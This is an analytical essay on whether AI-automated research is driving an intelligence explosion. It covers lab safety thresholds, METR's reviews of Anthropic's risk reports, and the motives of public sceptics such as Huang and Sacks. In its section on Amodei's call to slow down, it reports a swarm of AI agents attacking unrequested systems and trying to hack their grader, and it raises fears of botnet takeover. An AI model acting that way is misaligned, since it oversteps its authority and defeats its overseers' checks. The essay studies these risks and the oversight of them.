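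### The paper of September 28

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a research paper with 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. Stan reports that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose estimates of the feedback loop appeared earlier, are also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on that work.

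The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and says preliminary evidence suggests one is possible. It cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. It calculates that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and reports no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Most relevant to the present dispute, it says productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though newer systems are probably approaching it.

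They still want governments to act first, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". They ask policymakers for three things:

- **Visibility:** auditors placed inside frontier companies, and required reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and how companies divide their research spending.
- **Means of control:** safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on capability growth, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, isolated networks for AI research, and international agreements that countries can verify.
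- **Preparation:** emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control, along with ways for citizens and branches of government to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

By July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a much shorter statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

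To estimate r better, forecasters need to know how companies split their spending between human staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and the companies hold most of that information. According to GovAI, existing mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover AI research inside companies or does not specify which indicators companies must report.

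## What companies disclose about their own acceleration

A company can warn that AI is dangerous and still have a reason to report a low figure for its own acceleration. The largest developers have safety policies that promise extra safeguards or disclosure once AI reaches a set level of capability or acceleration. An acceleration factor above the threshold triggers these promises, but a general warning does not. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, almost exactly METR's estimate for the company in November.

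### Where the thresholds lie

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that can do the work of the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress in AI capability, so that one year brings as much as two would at baseline. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" this doubling relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The pace test therefore combines the second and third readings of "underway" with a forecast of the fourth.

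The February 2026 version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On April 2, Anthropic (2026) specified that "progress" meant progress in overall capability, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. But the two readings would have given different results. In March, Anthropic's research staff had reported producing about four times as much with AI, and even the rough corrected figure of 2.7 would have met a productivity threshold of two.

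If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and better internal testing for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The policy does not require Anthropic to pause development, though the company may choose to. The policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The added cost and scrutiny give the company some reason to stay below the threshold, but much less than a compulsory pause would.

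OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. The table uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold for pace | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | A model that could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | Five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
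| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. That is a much stricter commitment than Anthropic's, but it applies at a much faster pace. A company moving at twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's threshold for pace and fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind could argue either way, because its threshold says "substantially" without giving a number. A company with a vague threshold has less reason to report a low figure, because it can dispute what the figure means instead.

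### Sixteen answers in February

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

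In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all sixteen people thought the chance was 40% or all thought it was 1%.

Five of the sixteen participants at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

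METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes other features of the survey that could have pushed the answers down. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

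All of these faults made the model look less capable, but that is weak evidence that anyone deliberately sought a low result. People who design a survey to confirm that a model is safe can easily make such mistakes by accident. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

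METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument treated ruling out full automation as enough, even though AI could greatly speed up progress while people still chose the direction of research. METR's account of Anthropic in November describes a milder version of that case, with AI helping researchers more than replacing them.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covered models up to July 15 and dealt with acceleration directly. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor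 of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. At that factor, a year brings as much progress as 719 days at the old pace, versus 730 at a factor of exactly two. No existing measurement can detect that 11-day difference. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

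The public sentence may well have been true, but it didn't show how close Anthropic was to its threshold of two. It was consistent with both 1.3 and 1.97. It also left out the company's own doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. In that sense, Anthropic understated its acceleration in August.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by July 15. However, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not.

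Anthropic's reason for choosing the wording is harder to establish. It may have wanted to avoid the duties attached to the threshold. The report's layout could also explain the wording, because Anthropic has to state whether it has crossed a threshold of two, which makes "not yet" a natural answer. Anthropic also gave METR the private version with its doubts written out, which would be odd if it wanted to hide them from everyone.

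Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for leaving out the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review but let METR publish the 1.97 figure, so by November, at least, it did not treat the number as too sensitive to share. Knowing the number would also hardly help a rival train a model.

In June, Anthropic publicised an eightfold rise in its engineers' code output and warned that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Its wording was cautious only on the overall pace of progress, the one measure that carried an obligation. This may be because thresholds discourage companies from reporting high figures. A simpler explanation is that the pace of progress is harder to measure than code output.

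In the August report, Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought was probably the best model in the world at the time. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If companies build models specifically for research, a general index could understate how quickly AI is getting better at improving AI, even if everyone reports it honestly.

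Mowshowitz was grateful for the disclosures but does not expect companies to apply their thresholds literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he predicts that the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act on obvious dangers that their written rules don't cover. He would like them to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, since that is the point of committing in advance.

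### Meeting the threshold by expectation

On October 26, Anthropic warned in its first filing for a planned public share sale that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had already failed to recognise one in time. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

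*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same amendment that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models entirely on its own, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

METR published its findings on November 5, and the next day Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. A day later, it announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Both statements can be true, because a company can expect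 its pace to double before there is evidence of this in any one model.

The observed evidence was less clear than a factor of two suggests. METR's baseline included a relatively slow period before late 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the company's fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. If that pace was faster than METR's baseline, the factor under the policy would be lower. The policy's other comparison, with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, also gives a lower factor, which the AI Futures Project put at about 1.7 using METR's estimates. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if doubling the past pace, with AI as a substantial cause, is enough to meet the policy's threshold, but a stricter reader could say that Anthropic was still short of it in November.

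Relying on expectations avoids waiting for proof. By the time a benchmark trend shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is already finished. But a company that has to act on expectations could also have acted earlier. In August, its private central estimate was just below two. Whether it should have expected then to pass two depends on how far ahead it was supposed to look and how seriously it took its own view that the estimate was probably too high.

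If METR is right about the pace, the nearly four months between July 15 and November 10 brought almost eight months of progress at the old rate. That delay would matter a great deal if safeguards depended on the announcement. So far, the consequences are mostly unclear. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the data and its implications, and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

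Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to keep its account of the risks up to date. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Faster research attracts many investors, so Anthropic now had a reason to report a high figure as well as a reason to report a low one.

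### What METR saw and readers did not

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

As a result, readers cannot check METR's main reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up, or its analysis of several possible bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz notes is also missing. Anthropic also redacted forecasts of how future models would perform, which bear directly on the November 10 decision. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Outsiders can follow the argument from the AECI but have to take METR's word for much of the rest, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much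 more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious reason. A detailed account of how AI doubled the pace of research would be valuable to every competitor, and people who fear a hard takeoff have particular cause not to want it published. Anthropic would make the same redactions to protect its lead as to slow a race, so readers can infer little from them about which mattered more.

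The company also gave METR far more access than it had before:

| METR review in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February report, reviewed by May | Survey questions, a private supplement and answers to METR's questions | Could redact or veto, and redacted nothing |
| August section on misalignment, reviewed in October | The internal report alone | Could redact or veto, and redacted nothing |
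| August section on automated research and overall acceleration, reviewed in November | The private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively light and was conducted under older terms. By November, METR had seen much more that was worth protecting, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. More redactions are therefore not a sign that Anthropic had become more secretive.

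The access still had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August report.

The uncertainty inside Anthropic appears to be real. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company became less confident that its speed-up was below a factor of two, because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. Its staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. This uncertainty explains why an estimate near two might fall on either side, but not why the public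 version in August contained less of it than the private one.

An investigator would need the drafts of the August wording, and the discussions around them, to learn whether anyone chose that wording to avoid the threshold. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation, but he wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. He credits that proposal to the journalist Kelsey Piper. If legislators kept the material confidential, they could examine the acceleration and Anthropic's account of it without revealing the company's methods to competitors.

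## Who gains from saying there is no takeoff

Anthropic's safety policy gave the company a reason to report a speed-up just below twofold. Chipmakers, investors and government officials have no such threshold, but critics suspect that many of them have a broader interest in telling the public that nothing unusual is happening. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, published a paper on how scepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool. He called scepticism politicised when people voice it in public for a purpose other than improving understanding of the subject.

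Baum's model was the "tobacco strategy". From the 1950s, cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by promoting the idea that the science was unsettled, so that regulation seemed premature. Other industries later did the same with acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. They were trying to influence officials and the public rather than scientists, and they only needed those audiences to think the question was still unresolved.

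In 2018 Baum found only hints that people were using scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. Sceptics were not buying advertising, and a survey of 45 projects working on general AI had found only two that dismissed the risks. But he expected the strategy to work unusually well if anyone tried it, because the people building the technology understand it best and nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists. Many computer scientists were also already sceptical for reasons of their own, and some of the companies involved run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

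### A charge that needs no liars

Critics can make this case without accusing anyone of lying. A company that depends on fast growth will tend to hire and promote people who sincerely expect growth to be safe. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary is also more likely to have invested in AI. A rule that slows development would immediately cost a few firms a lot of money, while the harm from a mishandled takeoff would come later and fall on everyone, so those firms have the most reason to pay for lobbyists.

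Those who gain from denying a hard takeoff also need to sustain doubt only briefly. Tobacco companies had to do it for decades to protect their sales, but a hard takeoff lasts about a year at most, so the chance to regulate it passes within a year or two. Legislatures seldom act faster than that, even when nobody is trying to delay them.

The comparison with tobacco fails in some important ways, though. Cigarette companies did not warn that their product might kill everyone, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. Doctors could reach a consensus by comparing smokers with non-smokers, but there is no consensus on a takeoff, and some of the best sceptical arguments come from economists with no obvious stake in the answer. Baum himself acknowledged that the sceptics might be right, and that regulation could backfire even if they were wrong.

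The biggest difference is that a cigarette company could deny the link to cancer without making its cigarettes less attractive, whereas an AI company that persuaded everyone that AI was improving slowly would frighten off its investors. The industry has a strong interest in people believing that AI is safe and that regulation is harmful, but a much weaker one in people believing that progress is ordinary.

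### Three claims under one label

Critics often treat three claims as a single denial:

- No takeoff is happening.
- AI is improving very fast, perhaps even taking off, but people can manage it.
- Regulation would do harm whatever the pace.

Measurements like METR's bear on the first claim. The second depends on whether companies can test and control what they build, and the third on what a particular law requires. Someone can hold the third while expecting superintelligence next year. The best-known statements from people accused of playing down a takeoff mostly make the second or third claim.

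| Speaker | Date | Statement | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | August 2025 | Rivals overtaking one another "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off" | No takeoff |
| Marc Andreessen | November 2025 | "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer" | Regulation would do harm |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | "There is a 0% chance" that the world ends by 2030 | Manageable |
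| David Sacks | September 2026 | "I think this is becoming a panic" | Manageable |
| Donald Trump | September 2026 | "I'm not going to stifle growth" | Regulation would do harm |

Only the first of these arguments denies a takeoff outright, and Sacks made it before AI had taken over much of the research at any laboratory.

### Jensen Huang

Huang runs Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, which supplies the chips that much of the AI industry uses. He made his main statements within a ten-day period in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading companies should slow down.

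On September 14, at the All-In Summit, an event organised by a technology podcast, Huang described recursive self-improvement as a collection of reasonable engineering ideas, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript (2026). A model can learn from examples in its instructions, build up skills, reflect on its attempts, practise by reinforcement learning and generate artificial training data. Its developers can adjust a small set of added parameters without retraining the whole model, and later retrain the model on the accumulated experience. Huang complained that some people were using the term as a weapon by suggesting that the process would spiral out of control. He said a company could do all this internally, but would have to test a product and check that nothing had got worse before releasing it.

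His list of techniques describes how companies improve models reasonably well. It doesn't show that the loop is weak, because ordinary techniques can add up to an accelerating process if each round of improvement yields more than the last. His safeguard, testing before release, protects the public from a bad product but comes too late for the danger that researchers associate with a takeoff, which is an AI that its own developers can't control. The loop runs inside the laboratory, where a model can help build its successor months before either reaches a customer.

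Huang also conceded more than his critics tend to notice. The Chinese outlet DoNews reports that when one of the hosts asked whether AI had reached human-level intelligence, he said it had. According to the Chinese site ifeng, he added that superintelligence already exists in narrow fields, including driving and protein design. He was using these terms loosely, since he also said that a self-driving car doesn't need to be able to make an omelette, but someone trying to persuade people that nothing unusual is happening would be unlikely to make these claims.

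Huang's best argument was about the record of past forecasts. He recalled predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months. The radiologist example is good because demand for radiologists has grown. The code example is much weaker, because Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in the month Huang spoke. The prediction was wrong about programmers as a whole, but it came true later than predicted at the leading laboratories, which are where a takeoff would begin.

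Huang's 0% figure for the chance of the end of the world comes from an interview with CBS. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Joshua Hong, 2026) reports that he called concerns about AI safety legitimate but said the industry's dire warnings were not grounded in "science". His figure would be compatible with a hard takeoff in 2027 that went well, but it is hard to defend as an estimate of risk. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that the laboratories' own safety frameworks are built for uncertainty and do not use zero.

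Dina also thinks Huang's position had hardened, but the change looks more like a difference in emphasis. At the summit, Huang said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. In the excerpt in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, which appeared only four days later, on September 18, he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, regardless of anyone else. Hong quotes a fuller version from the interview: "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should."

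On September 23, he repeated the condition on the Ezra Klein Show, saying, according to Wallstreetcn, that a company that had lost control should not release products until it had regained control. He objected to companies seeking exemptions from antitrust and product liability law on the grounds that their technology was too powerful, though he did not oppose regulation itself. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports that he preferred existing laws to new ones. He also accused the people issuing warnings of having their own motives.

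Nvidia has a clear financial interest in this question. Huang told Klein that the world's computing needs might grow a billionfold. He said that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build and can be rented out for $40 billion to $50 billion a year. On those figures, a six-month halt that left one such centre idle would cost its owner $20 billion to $25 billion in rent, and the owner would probably order fewer chips next time.

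But the same figures make sense only if AI becomes far more capable and far more widely used. A customer who believed progress was ordinary, or about to level off, would have little reason to spend $50 billion. So Nvidia gains if people think AI is advancing quickly and safely, which is roughly what Huang says. His interest gives others reason to check his claims about safety, but much less reason to suspect him of hiding a takeoff.

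One of his recommendations would probably slow his customers' progress on capability. He said that Nvidia puts 80% of its research and development resources into verification, that AI laboratories put about 80% into making models more capable, and that the laboratories should gradually reverse their ratio. This would not necessarily hurt Nvidia, because testing models also takes chips.

### David Sacks

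Sacks has faced the charge of self-interest more than Huang has, because he made policy while holding investments in the industry. When he argued in August 2025 that no rapid takeoff was happening, he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was a special government employee, a status that lets outsiders keep some private business interests. The Daily Signal reports that such service is limited to 130 days, which Sacks did not serve consecutively.

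By December 2025 David Sacks had sold his stakes in companies including Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story. TheWrap reports that The New York Times had counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them linked to AI. The Times also alleged that he had pushed for looser rules that could bring Nvidia and other chipmakers up to $200 billion in new sales worldwide.

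Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Reuters reported. The council advises on a wider range of technology than his old post covered and has no direct power over it. Its members include Huang, Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In July, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) still described Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who had steered policy to the industry's benefit. The project campaigns against corporate influence on government, so its criticism is unsurprising.

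Sacks was an outside adviser rather than a White House official when he made his statements in September 2026, although CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a top Trump adviser on AI. In that interview, he said the fears were becoming a panic and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had renewed the calls for reform. At the summit, Huang praised Coxon's courage in speaking up but rejected his predictions.

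Sacks also made an argument that deserves an answer whatever he owns. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarises it as saying that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission. He is right about a single company, since no law forces Anthropic to train its next model, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they might break antitrust law, which is presumably why some of them want the government involved. Sacks's argument is a fair reply to a company that blames the government for its own pace, but it doesn't rebut a proposal that binds every company at once.

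Sacks responded to the conflict-of-interest concerns by saying that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings "at a substantial cost to my net worth" and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*, his lawyers wrote that he had sold the relevant holdings within the time his ethics agreements required and that some claims about his influence were "completely made up". Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis.

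Sacks may well have lost money by taking the job and still kept investments that his policies helped. A waiver allows an official to work despite a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The number of investments is also a poor measure of the conflict's size. According to the Times, his filings don't give the value of what he kept, and "tied to AI" could describe almost any software company in 2026.

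It isn't obvious which conclusion Sacks's portfolio would favour. An investor in hundreds of smaller companies does best when many AI models compete and prices fall, which is the market Sacks described in 2025. If one laboratory got far ahead of the others, many of those companies might become worthless. That gives him a reason to hope no laboratory is far ahead, and perhaps to believe it too readily. But he based his argument on public model rankings, which anyone can check and which his investments could not have changed.

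Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest opponents, also thought the investments mattered little. He told NPR that his complaint was not about conflicts of interest: "My bigger problem is his judgment."

### Trump, Andreessen and LeCun

Trump telephoned Huang during the summit interview, which Sacks co-hosted with three others, and spoke to the audience over the loudspeakers. He called the fear of AI a hoax, said that robots would not take over the world, and compared data centres to oil for the next 20 to 25 years. Huang afterwards praised him for seeing through the hoax despite contrary polls. The same day, PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) covered his rejection of calls for more oversight.

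Trump accepts that AI will bring great change, but he denies that it is dangerous or needs new rules. In the post in which he refused to stifle its growth, he predicted that it would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet itself". He also said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with the problems, and announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force and a new AI czar, without giving a name or date for either.

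His most obvious interest is political, because he presents investment in data centres as one of his achievements. He may also gain a more direct interest on the government's behalf. Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported in June that he was considering having the government buy stakes in AI companies. A government that owned shares in the firms it regulated would lose money if it slowed them down. This was only a possibility in June, so it can't explain much of what he said in September.

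Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. He complained about the cost of a patchwork of state laws and called for federal legislation instead, on behalf of what he calls "Little Tech". The complaint is partly valid, since a start-up with ten employees can't track 50 sets of rules as easily as Google can. But it applies equally whether AI is improving slowly or explosively, so it is not a denial of a takeoff. It is also a poor argument against laws that exempt small companies, as the main state laws on frontier AI largely do.

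Yann LeCun comes closest to making the first claim. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, and has argued since at least 2022 that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world. If he is right, a loop in which language models build better language models will stall. Recent results in mathematics and programming count against a broad version of this view, but much less against a version limited to physical tasks.

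LeCun now has a financial reason to say there is no takeoff. He left Meta to start a company that is developing a different kind of AI, and it should find investors more easily if they lose faith in language models. But he held the same view at Meta while it was spending heavily on language models, so the view is unlikely to have come from his new financial interest. His position on regulation is harder to separate from Meta's. In 2024 he and Meta both opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Meta released its models for anyone to download and feared being held liable for what people did with them.

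### What the companies stood to lose

The clearest case of industry influence is an executive order Trump signed in December 2025 instructing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". States had passed more than 100 AI laws by then, most of which targeted deepfakes or required companies to disclose more about their systems. Michigan Public reports that Sacks had proposed the idea several times before, but the White House had shelved it. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the measure for months, arguing that a patchwork of laws would hamper the AI boom and give China an edge.

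The companies could make all of those arguments for overriding state laws without denying a takeoff. The race with China is a stronger argument if AI is about to become extremely powerful. Six months before the order, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that "the takeoff has started", and his company still lobbied for the order.

The two state laws that matter most for a takeoff are also fairly mild. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, which is what Anthropic spent on computing power about every 13 minutes in the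 third quarter of 2026. Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models.

A company would have little reason to mislead the world about a takeoff just to avoid duties like these. It would have a much stronger reason if the rules could delay a release or cap the pace of research. The executive order of June 2026 came closer to such rules. It set up a voluntary framework under which the government can see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models, which did not return until July 1. An analysis in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

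Going nineteen days without its best products probably cost Anthropic far more than any fine under the RAISE Act would. The episode also complicates the view that the administration plays down AI to spare the industry. Three months before Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, his government had treated two AI models as dangerous enough to take off the market.

Andreessen Horowitz also put money into elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new network of campaign groups with more than $100 million. The network wanted a single national approach to AI and opposed candidates it considered hostile to the industry. Its first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. After the November 2026 midterms, the newsletter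 Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and groups campaigning for AI safety had done well.

This is a large change from 2018, when Baum saw no major spending by sceptics. But the money went to oppose regulation, and one of the best-known donors was Brockman, the president of a company whose stated goal is to automate AI research, so he clearly does not expect AI to be ordinary. People with very different expectations of AI oppose regulation, so a donation is weak evidence of what the donor thinks about a takeoff.

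### Influence and motive

The records show a good deal about influence. Sacks held AI investments while he shaped AI policy. Three companies lobbied for an order that Trump then signed, and Huang and Andreessen sit on a council that advises the president. Wealthy donors tried to defeat the sponsor of a state law they opposed. Anyone who wants tighter conflict-of-interest rules can argue for them from these facts without settling whether a takeoff is underway.

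The motive behind any particular statement still has to be inferred. Huang might believe everything he says about safety, and his lifelong experience of testing chips would be enough to explain why he sees AI safety as an engineering problem. Sacks might have reached the same conclusions without any investments. Critics can reasonably say that neither man has much reason to look for evidence that he is wrong, which is a weaker but more plausible charge than deceit.

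To show deceit, critics would need evidence that someone privately believed in a takeoff while publicly denying it. Baum notes that ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science of global warming while the company's publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. An equivalent in AI might be an internal Nvidia forecast of an intelligence explosion, or a memo in which an investor expects one and plans to deny it. No such evidence has come to light about Huang, Sacks, Andreessen or LeCun. The best-documented gap between private and public wording in this dispute is in Anthropic's August risk report, although the company has warned about recursive self-improvement more loudly than almost any of its rivals.

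## Who gains from saying there is one, and how much motive should count

People who say a takeoff has begun face the same suspicion as people who deny it. Jensen Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero in a CBS interview. He said the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who give them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". According to Hong, he added that he did not know what their motives were. Other critics say that talk of a takeoff sells AI products, raises share prices, distracts the public from present harms and invites rules that shut out smaller rivals.

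### Amodei's call to slow down

These accusations grew louder after September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His second reason was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

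Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

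He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported two days later that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. Elon Musk was among those who responded favourably, but his support adds little evidence because he was relying on the same testimony that everyone else was trying to assess. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them".

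Amodei (2026) went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

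### Hype and the share price

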